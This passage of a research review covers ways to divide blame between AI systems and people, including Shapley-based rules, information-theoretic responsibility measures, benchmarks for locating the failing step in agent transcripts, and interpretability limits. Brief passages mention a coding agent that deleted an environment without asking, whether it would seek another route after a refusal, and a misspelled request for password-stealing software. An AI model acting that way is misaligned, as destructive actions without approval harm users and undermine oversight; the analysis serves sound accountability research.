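When shares depend on how contributors are listed, each side has a reason to add contributors from the other side. A vendor would want the hospital's rota manager and purchasing committee listed separately, and the hospital would want the vendor's data supplier listed. The list can also count one chain of events twice. If the software gave a wrong result because the vendor tested it badly, listing both "the AI" and "the vendor" gives that side half of the total in a list of four. One could instead divide responsibility between organisations first and then within each of them, but Young's conditions don't determine which method to choose.

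### When people could have acted together

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to solve a different problem, which is that each member of a group can look blameless when the group is clearly to blame. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. No fisherman could have changed much alone, so a definition based only on individual acts gives each of them a degree of blame close to zero.

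Friedenberg and Halpern start from an earlier definition of blameworthiness by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. If an alternative act would have made the outcome less likely by δ at an extra cost of c, the formula gives δ × (N − c)/N, where N sets how heavily cost counts. Blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same formula to groups and include the cost of coordinating, so the fishermen are very blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on fines, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them speak the same language. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members.

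As an example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four yes votes, and the bill fails because five members vote no. Members could have joined in putting social pressure on the committee, at a cost of 100 each, and each participant would have raised everyone's chance of voting yes by five percentage points. In the basic case, a member who voted no thought each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes and would have paid 2,000 to change their own vote. Each of the other rows changes one detail of this case.

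| Member | Group's blameworthiness | Member's own |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing their own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds three points per participant, not five | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the third row, the group is less blameworthy than in the basic case because it had weaker means of passing the bill. But the member is slightly more blameworthy because their vote mattered more. The member who voted yes still gets some blame for not pressing the others.

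Each row uses that member's own beliefs, so the figures in the last column are not shares of a single total. The same would happen if one calculated a hospital's blame from its beliefs about the software and the vendor's blame from the vendor's beliefs. To get shares that add up, someone has to choose one set of beliefs for everybody, such as those a reasonable person would have held.

The method suits joint errors in which the main failure was that people didn't talk to each other. For example, twenty radiologists may each know that refusing to sign unread scans would only send those scans to a colleague, while all twenty together could have made the hospital lower its quota. The method suits the software less well, because an investigator would have to assign it beliefs and costs, and it is not obvious what those would be for a program that labels scans.

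### Five rules and a conflict between them

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare five rules for dividing blame among agents that act together over many steps. The amount to divide is the gap between how well the agents could have done and how well they did on average. The method calculates how much of that gap each group of agents could have closed by acting as well as possible while everyone else acted as before.

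- Marginal contribution blames each agent for whatever it could have fixed alone.
- The Shapley value averages over orders, as above.
- The Banzhaf index also averages what an agent adds to groups, but gives every group equal weight instead of every order.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as it can without charging any group for more than that group could have fixed.
- Average participation, which is their own proposal, takes what each group could have fixed, splits it equally among the members who matter to some group, and averages over all groups.

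If a correct result and a competent check are the best the two parties could do, the rules treat the missed cancer as follows.

| Rule | AI | Radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Shapley | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 1 |
| Average participation | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

Max-efficient rationality allows any split within those ranges that adds up to 1, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. The Banzhaf index matches the Shapley value for two agents but can differ from it for three or more. If any two of three contributors could have prevented an outcome together but none could have alone, the Banzhaf index gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If each of four contributors could have prevented the outcome alone, it gives each of them 1/8, for a total of 0.5.

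Triantafyllou and colleagues then check which properties each rule has.

| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total never exceeds the gap | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total equals the gap | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |
| No group blamed for more than it could fix | No | No | No | Yes | No |
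| Equal contributors get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents who make no difference get none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame rises with what an agent adds to groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Doing better never raises an agent's blame | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker version |

Surprisingly, the Shapley value lacks the property in the last row. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine that property with three others: the shares add up to the gap, equal contributors receive equal blame, and agents who make no difference receive none.

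The proof needs only two agents, who each choose action 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 0, they earn nothing. If one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, they earn 2, the maximum. Any other pair of actions earns 0.9. Suppose both choose 0. Either agent could have raised their earnings to 2 by choosing 2 instead, so each gets a blame of 1. Now suppose the first agent does better and chooses 1, so that they earn 0.9 and fall short of the maximum by only 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve the result, so it gets no blame. The first agent gets all the blame, which raises its share from 1 to 1.1.

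An AI system that partly fixes a fault, in a way that leaves the human nothing useful to do, could receive a larger share of responsibility than one that does nothing. If vendors had to pay according to their systems' shares, they might have reason to hold back the improvement.

One of the paper's simulations resembles human supervision of an AI. One agent moves around a grid with hazards, and another can override it at a small cost, relying on a model of the first agent's behavior. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned the supervisor the least blame when its model was accurate, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. In a second simulation, four agents had to coordinate, and marginal contribution did badly. When success required at least two of them to change, it assigned no blame to anyone, because no agent could have fixed anything alone.

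The choice of rule depends on the purpose. Someone dividing a bill needs the shares to add up to the total and can accept odd incentives, while someone setting penalties to improve future conduct may prefer average participation and leave part of the gap unassigned.

All five rules also score average performance. Triantafyllou and colleagues contrast this with their 2022 work on actual causes, which concerns specific events. In that work, they fix a similar incentive problem in Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. An agent could lower its degree of responsibility by making more mistakes, because the degree falls as more changes are needed to avert the outcome. Their replacement measure prevents this.

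### When nobody knows how the parties usually act

The calculations so far assume that the investigator knows how each agent behaves, but usually this has to be estimated from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a single best estimate typically led to too much blame for an agent, and that the excess grew with the uncertainty.

One remedy is to assume the best overall performance that the evidence allows. This keeps the total blame from being too high, but an individual agent can still be blamed too much. A stricter remedy takes its name from William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This remedy calculates each agent's blame under every pattern of behaviour consistent with the evidence and uses the lowest figure.

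The same idea works for the missed cancer. Suppose the hospital knows only that a competent reader would miss between 20% and 60% of such cancers after a wrong AI result. The AI's Shapley share is then between 0.55 and 0.75, and the radiologist's is between 0.25 and 0.45. Taking the lowest figure for each gives 0.55 and 0.25, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. That protects both parties, but the patient's family might wonder who will compensate them for the remaining fifth. Triantafyllou and colleagues also acknowledge that agents who expect too little blame have less reason to behave well. In their simulations, rules that assigned more blame in total tended to be less robust to uncertainty, although marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality did poorly on both measures and soon assigned no blame.

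### Outcomes that are partly luck

Even careful conduct can end badly, so Mu and Najib divide only the risk that the parties could have avoided together. For their two cars at the snowy junction, a crash is certain if neither brakes. Its probability is 0.6 if only the second car brakes, 0.2 if only the first does and 0.12 if both do. The Shapley formula averages how much a car's braking lowers this probability when the other car brakes and when it doesn't. The first car's share is therefore (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64, and the second's is (0.08 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24. If both had braked and still crashed, neither would have borne any responsibility.

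Mu and Najib prove that the shares of responsibility they assign add up to the avoidable part of the risk, are equal for equal contributors, and are zero for a party that made no difference. They also consider agents that anticipate their own shares and weigh them against rewards such as a shorter journey, and show how to compute stable combinations of strategies.

But these shares describe the risk before the crash. Suppose investigators find from the road surface that the first car would certainly have stopped if it had braked, and that the second would have slid through regardless. Then only the first car's failure to brake affected the outcome, and the same formula gives it a share of 1 and the second car 0. Shares of 0.64 and 0.24 are reasonable for someone designing a braking policy, but an investigator with better evidence should replace them.

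### Measuring the human's share with information theory

Another approach looks at how much the final decisions vary once one knows what the machine said. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and chose. H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows Y. The human's share is 0 if Y determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of Y.

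Suppose software marks half of all scans as suspicious, and the radiologist agrees with it on 90% of the marked scans and 90% of the unmarked ones. Then H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is 0.47 bits, so the radiologist's share is 47%. If the radiologist agrees on 99% of each group, the share is 8%.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system in which a human has the final say over every target and makes the best use of all the information. The human's share fell below 20% when the automation was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. When the two were equally good, the human's share was 40–60% if both were accurate and 60–80% if both were poor. The share was also higher when the human and the system's designers put very different values on the possible mistakes, because the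 human then had less reason to follow the recommendation. Keeping a person in the loop therefore doesn't ensure that the person has much effect. In experiments with people aided by classifiers, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found that the model could predict both people's behaviour and their sense of responsibility, once it allowed for some systematic biases.

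The measure describes a workflow, not a single decision. Entropy is a property of a distribution, so calculating it requires many decisions made under stable conditions, and a single missed cancer provides only one scan, one output and one signature. A low share also does not mean that the human could not have prevented the error. A radiologist who signs everything unread has a share of zero, although a glance at this scan might have saved the patient. A radiologist who overrides the software at random would have a high share without contributing any knowledge. The measure is useful for testing whether a hospital's human review has any effect, but accepting it as a defence for the reviewer would reward signing without reading.

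Douer and Meyer accept that the average measure can't be calculated for a single event, and in 2023 they added two measures that can. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares the probabilities a rational person would reach from all the evidence with those they would reach from the machine's output alone and from their own observation alone. The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person could have known.

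In the worked example, 20% of objects are signals, and the system is better than the human at detecting them. The system reports a signal, and on that evidence alone the probability that the object is a signal is 72%. The human's own observation alone puts it at 1%, and combining the two gives 8%. The human therefore rejects the object, which turns out to be a signal. The human supplied 79% of the information, but the decision was reasonable, with a known 8% chance of being wrong.

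This is a useful warning against treating a large share as a sign of fault. But both measures require someone to put a number on what the human saw and on how bad each mistake would be. The measures also describe what a perfectly rational person would have made of the evidence, which may be far from what the radiologist was thinking. The reasonableness score depends on the choice of units too, because it uses exponentials of the costs and benefits. Multiplying all of them by ten makes a slightly worse choice look much less reasonable.

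### Does whoever does more get more of the blame?

One complaint about all these rules is that they penalise the party that does more of the work. Software that reads every scan has more chances to err than a radiologist who reads a few. Mu and Najib's car with better brakes gets the larger share of responsibility because it could have done more. In Douer and Meyer's measure, a radiologist who thinks independently has a larger share than one who defers.

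Some rules for dividing responsibility compare each party's actual conduct with a baseline. A suitable baseline largely prevents these rules from giving a party a larger share just because it did more work. Suppose software reads 10,000 scans and misses 20 cancers, while a radiologist working separately reads 1,000 and misses 4. Compared with a perfect reader, the software accounts for 20 of the 24 misses. If the baseline is instead a competent reader who misses 2 per 1,000, the software has no excess misses and the radiologist has two. Work done to the expected standard adds nothing to a party's share because it matches the baseline.

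The baseline also has to exclude alternatives that nobody should have taken. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other was driving lawfully and would probably have avoided it by speeding. A rule based only on consequences assigns more blame to the lawful driver. If the baseline allows only lawful driving, that driver's share falls to zero. The driver who ran the stop sign still gets no share, so holding that driver responsible requires an argument based on the traffic violation.

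This reply doesn't work for Douer and Meyer's average measure, which has no baseline to adjust. It works for the other rules only if the hospital and the vendor can first agree on how carefully a radiologist should check a scan that the software has marked clear.

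## Finding the failing step in an AI agent's transcript

To divide responsibility, someone first has to find the acts that went wrong, which is hard when an AI agent has taken dozens of steps. In automated failure attribution, a program reads the transcript of a failed run and identifies the failing step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Many of these runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together in different roles, such as planning or browsing the web. For those runs, the program also has to identify the agent that took the step.

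These teams include no people, but researchers who study them can score an attribution, which investigators of joint errors usually cannot do. The researchers can compare the program's answer with a label chosen by experts, or correct the step it named and run the agents again.

### How experts labelled Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The agents tried to answer real-world questions that often required web searches or reading files. Some transcripts come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and these have at most 10 steps. The others come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

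The but-for test, applied to one step at a time, defines a decisive error. A step qualifies if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, keeping everything before it the same and letting the later steps adjust. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the decisive error.

Three experts applied this definition by reading the transcripts, without rerunning the agents. They divided the transcripts among themselves. For each one, they named an agent, a step and a reason, and noted any doubts. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, then checked samples of one another's work for consistency. The labelling took about 84 hours in total.

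In 2025, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. When GPT-4o received a whole short transcript at once, it found the step about 13% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing. The methods did better in aggregate, and all of them correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often across the Magentic-One transcripts. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve, even if many individual attributions are wrong.

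### Results as of October 2026

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several of them and some small open-weight models, such as Qwen 7B, on Who&When.

| Model and method | Short: right agent | Short: right step | Long: right agent | Long: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
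| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 7B, best prompt | 39.7% | 14.3% | 64.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 61.9% | 47.6% | 60.7% | 28.6% |

Claude Opus 5 identifies the right agent more often in long transcripts than in short ones, but the right step less often. One likely reason is that the long transcripts all come from the same team, whose web-browsing agent makes more of the decisive errors than any other agent, so the agent is easier to guess. Each agent also acts many times in a long run, so a program can identify the right agent but pick the wrong step.

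Zheng and colleagues do not give the size of their test sets, but all their percentages fit 63 short and 28 long transcripts. For example, 35.7% is 10 out of 28. Who&When contains 126 short and 58 long transcripts (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*), so Zheng and colleagues probably used about half to train the probes. With so few cases, the scores are imprecise. Ten correct out of 28 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 21% to 54%, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on long transcripts by one case.

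Specialised methods help too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a filter on successful runs to pick out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run. A language model then judges only those steps and their immediate context. Combined with an existing attribution method, the filter raised accuracy over all 184 transcripts to 72.3% for identifying the agent at fault and 50.0% for identifying the step, but it found the right step in only 31.0% of the long transcripts.

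### Reading the answer from inside the model

The last row of the table comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Zheng and colleagues ran each small model over a transcript and recorded its activations at the end of every step. The probe gives each step a score

s = w·x + b

where x is the rescaled list of activations, and w and b are numbers learnt from transcripts whose failing step is known. The probe's answer is the step with the highest score. For Qwen 7B, it was right in 47.6% of short transcripts, whereas the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%.

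Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the failing step but do not state it. But the comparison is uneven because the probe learnt from labelled examples and the prompted model did not. The labels follow patterns, such as the tendency for labelled steps to come early in Magentic-One's transcripts. A probe could learn such patterns from activations that merely reflect a step's position or which agent took it, even if the model had not detected the error. A classifier trained on position and agent name alone could show how much this matters. Zheng and colleagues also recorded activations at two places in every layer of the model and do not explain how they chose the place used for the reported score. If they chose it by its results on the test set, the score is too high.

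The researchers also altered the models' internal computation to strengthen the link between the parts that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on short transcripts to 30.2%, so the models can answer better than they normally do. However, the researchers again used labelled examples to select the parts.

The best prompted frontier models outscore the best probes by three transcripts in each test set. For now, an investigator would do at least as well by prompting a frontier model as by probing a small one.

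### Is there one right answer?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores of 2025 to the benchmark rather than the models. For the paper's own benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently examined 289 failed runs. They marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst faults a step because the agents should have searched the web first, in that analyst's view, while another accepts the step as a reasonable attempt to solve the problem with code.

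MP-Bench therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them, rather than naming a single correct step, and scores a model on how well the model's ranking matches. A perfect score is 1. On runs by automatically assembled teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. On the longer runs by Magentic-One, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that models can attribute failures well when the benchmark allows for several perspectives.

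Their evidence shows that experts can read the same transcript differently, but not that the models of 2025 were good at the task. The Who&When labels have stayed the same, yet the best step accuracy has risen from 26% to 52% on short transcripts and from 14% to 39% on long ones. Models could not have improved this much if the labels were arbitrary, unless newer models had seen the labels in training, which is possible because the benchmark is public. A score of 0.44 is also far from a match with the experts, and because a ranking score gives partial credit, a model can do well on it and still often put the wrong step first.

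The experts' disagreement may also partly reflect their instructions. Nobody asked them to pick one step or the earliest one, so a strict expert could mark ten steps where a lenient one marked two. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, for which three experienced developers labeled one failing step per run. Before any discussion, the developers' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two measures are not directly comparable, but 0.64 suggests that a clear rule removes much of the disagreement.

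Researchers have chosen different rules for identifying the failing step. Suppose one agent invents a figure at step 5, and at step 7 a second agent, whose job is to check figures, lets it through. Correcting either step would save the run. Under the Who&When rule, the failing step is 5. The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also favour the step that introduced an error over later ones that pass it on. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the failing step is 7, because the run was still recoverable until the checker let the figure through.

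The first rule would attribute the missed cancer to the AI system, and the second would attribute it to the radiologist. The but-for test counts both errors as causes, so it cannot show which rule is better. Chen and colleagues' rule depends on what each party was supposed to do, so it is closer to a judgement of fault.

The Who&When definition, like the but-for test, identifies no failing step when either of two errors would have ruined the run on its own. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to such cases by naming the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

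A single label can therefore mark a reasonable answer as wrong, as In and colleagues argue. But much of the models' poor performance in 2025 came from their own errors.

### What fuller records add

Missing evidence is a simpler explanation for some of the errors. The Who&When transcripts contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. If an agent gives a wrong answer, a reader can't tell whether it reasoned badly or never received a crucial part of the task. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

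One group of researchers built a benchmark of 220 failed runs with full records, including each agent's inputs, its instructions and the system's design. They gave GPT-4o tools for searching these records, then withheld parts of the records.

| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the task and system description | 57% | 23% |
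| Everything | 66% | 30% |

The missing records affect step accuracy more than agent accuracy. For joint errors, this supports keeping the documents and messages a model read, since a log of its answers alone may make another party's omission look like the model's mistake.

GPT-4o was an old model by then, and a newer one might need fewer clues. But failing steps early in a transcript may remain hard to find even with better models. In Magentic-One's runs, the attributions were right for 52% of failing steps in the last third of the transcript and only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may not show until much later, after the agents have tried several other approaches.

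### Replaying the run with one step corrected

A replay can test an attribution without labels. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which small models failed at tasks such as refunding late deliveries. They tested each diagnosis as follows.

1. A model reads the whole transcript, knowing that the run failed, and names one step and one replacement action.
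2. Software restores the simulated office to its state just before that step, checking that every recorded result comes out the same.
3. The software carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times.
4. The software repeats the procedure five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo. The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of them succeeded.

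Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 runs could not be repaired by any model.

In one 44-step run, the agent issued refunds for late deliveries but sent the customer an inadequate email. The models gave different answers about what to change.

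| Step changed | Replacement action | Successes after the change | Successes after the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 1 or 3 of 5, depending on the order | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

This result supports part of the argument by In and colleagues, since changing step 34 or step 43 could save the run. But changing the refund at step 42 made success less likely, so a plausible diagnosis can be wrong.

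Replaying a run shows where a correction would work, which may not be where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could save the run. Agreeing with a label is also a different skill from repairing a run. GPT-6 Astra ranked first at choosing the step that most other models chose, but only eighth at repairing runs.

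A replay is informative only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They restored 24 saved states and compared what followed with the original run. The replay differed from the original for 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. Once that position was saved too, the replay matched the original for all 24 states. Five restored copies of the same state agreed with one another, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem.

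The differences did not change whether the task succeeded in this test, which used a fixed program instead of a language model. A real agent might change its plan when a tool fails. Outside a simulation, restoring the original state is even harder because websites change and other users keep working.

When several steps interact, replay can also give each step a share of the effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns an agent with different combinations of steps changed, then divides the effect among the steps using the Shapley value. In an artificial case with two equally important steps, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct values. Shah validated it only on artificial cases of this kind, where the answer was known in advance.

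### When one of the steps belongs to a person

Investigators could use replay to test how an agent would have responded if the human working with it had acted differently. For the reported Kiro deletion, they could restore a copy of the environment, replace the engineer's approval with a refusal, and run the agent from that point many times. This would show how often the agent looks for another way to delete the environment, which investigators would otherwise have to assume.

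It is harder to test the effect of correcting the agent's proposal instead, because the investigators need to know what the engineer would have done next. As with the radiologist, they can only estimate that from how comparable people respond. Replay alone can therefore produce more evidence about the effects of the human's choices than about how the AI influenced those choices.

Some human contributions have no step number. A transcript may record an approval but not the manager who set the permissions months earlier or the reviewer who never looked, so a program that must choose a step from the transcript cannot select either of them. Adding the user's request and the permissions as the opening steps would help, but would make the choice of rule matter even more. If a person writes a vague request and later approves the result, the earliest-error rule may select the request and the missed-check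 rule may select the approval. Either choice would attribute the error to the person, however badly the agent behaved in between.

An investigator reading a transcript after a failure also has an advantage over the human who supervised the run, because later steps can make the mistake obvious. Canale and Soulis had four models diagnose failed runs afterwards and also supervise the same runs live, without knowing how they would end. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when diagnosing afterwards and by 30.6 points when supervising live. The other three showed no clear difference, so the gap may be particular to that model. Still, before faulting an engineer for approving a command, an investigator should ask what the engineer could see at the time.

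## What interpretability tools can show about the AI's part

An investigator can replay a run and learn that an agent would probably delete the environment again, or that a refusal would have stopped the deletion, but the replay doesn't explain why the agent proposed it. To study that, the investigator can use interpretability tools to examine how the model turns its input into an output.

Explaining why a model produced an output does not show how much the output mattered. In the missed-cancer example, a correct AI result would have lowered the probability of a miss by 0.9, whatever made the actual result wrong. If investigators discover that the software marked the scan as clear because the hospital's new scanner produces darker images than those in the training data, that figure stays the same. But the hospital may now share responsibility for changing the scanner, and the vendor for not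 warning that brightness mattered. An explanation of the AI's error is therefore most useful for identifying the people who contributed to it and preventing similar errors.

### Scoring the parts of the input

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by its effect on the output. The parts, called features, might be regions of a scan, words in a prompt or entries on a loan application. An investigator could use the scores to discover that diagnostic software had relied on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

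SHAP, one of the most popular methods, calculates its scores as Shapley values. The same formula gave the AI 0.6 and the radiologist 0.4 of the responsibility for the missed cancer, but SHAP uses it to divide the gap between the model's output in this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases among the input features. A SHAP score of 0.6 for one region of the scan therefore implies nothing about the software's share of responsibility.

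Different methods often give conflicting scores. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. One data scientist recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted toward denial according to one method and against denial according to another.

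The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a program that sorted news articles by topic, they listed the 11 most important words according to each method. For most pairs of methods, under 10% of the words were in the same position on both lists. On images, agreement was much higher between two methods that scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but almost absent between two that scored single pixels (0.001). When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or offered no way to decide.

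Interpretability methods can disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that every method is wrong. Some measure the effect of a tiny change to the input, while SHAP compares the input with other cases. But in a dispute, the vendor's and hospital's experts could each pick the method that suits their client.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more basic limit. It applies to SHAP, to another common method called Integrated Gradients, and to any other method with these two properties:

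- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output for this case minus its average output over the comparison cases.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose the software's suspicion score depends only on image brightness. This scan scores 0.3, and the comparison scans also average 0.3. Completeness then requires the attribution for brightness to be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Yet a slightly brighter version of the same scan might score 0.9. An investigator who took the zero to mean that brightness made no difference would miss the cause of the error.

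The theorem covers model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Some models in these classes have identical attributions but respond in opposite ways when a feature changes. Someone who sees only the attributions therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, or change it at all. This is a worst-case result and does not apply to simple linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods could fail on average, including in tests on eight standard datasets.

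Investigators can decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model many times to find out. If they suspect that a scan's brightness caused the error, they can brighten the scan and see whether the result changes. This applies the but-for test to the model's input, and it requires only the ability to run the same version of the software.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally good models can depend on different features. For example, if dense tissue usually looks bright, one model might use density and another brightness. For a single incident, stability across models is the easiest of the three to give up, since only one model was involved. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features together, which would give an investigator a coarser but more defensible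 answer.

### Tracing the steps inside the model

Feature attribution doesn't show what happens between the input and the output. Attribution graphs try to show those steps for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate the parts of the language model that process information at each word. Its units are also called "features", but here the word means something inside the model. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.
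2. They substitute this network for the parts it imitates. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as it was on this prompt. Correction terms called error nodes make the final output match the original exactly.
3. They calculate each feature's direct effect on each later one as A = a × w, where a is how active the earlier feature was and w is the strength of the connection.
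4. They remove the least influential parts of the graph, which typically shrinks it tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.
5. They suppress or boost features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

For example, researchers gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph contained separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer. In the Amazon case where an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, a similar graph might help establish whether the advice came from the outdated wiki page or from something the model learnt in training.

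Interpretability tools leave much of the computation unexplained. Without the correction terms, the best imitation of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes, which have no explanation.

A graph of a model's computation sometimes omits the step that matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, correctly picked 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War. The graph connected the answer to the letter B but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. In another test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd capitals and misspellings. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace why, because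 nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes.

Failures to act are especially hard to trace because an attribution graph normally includes only active features. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, which features for familiar names can suppress. When Haiku invents an answer, researchers have to explain why the declining features stayed inactive. Similarly, if a coding agent deletes an environment without asking first, the investigator has to guess which inactive feature would have made it ask.

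### Changing the model's activations

The last step of the method gives the strongest evidence because it is a but-for test inside the model. Researchers set a component's activity to zero, or replace it with the component's activity on a different prompt (activation patching), and see whether the output changes. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

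These interventions share the but-for test's trouble with overdetermination, since Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to the same result in parallel.

Newer results raise doubts about circuit discovery, a related technique for finding the parts of a model responsible for a whole task, such as addition. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two methods to six tasks and five models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

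| Circuits compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same task, two different methods | 0.23 |
| Two different tasks, same method | 0.56 |

The second figure is for the method that found more overlap between tasks. With that method, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off other tasks' circuits. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but they varied greatly between examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up about 4% of any one example's circuit.

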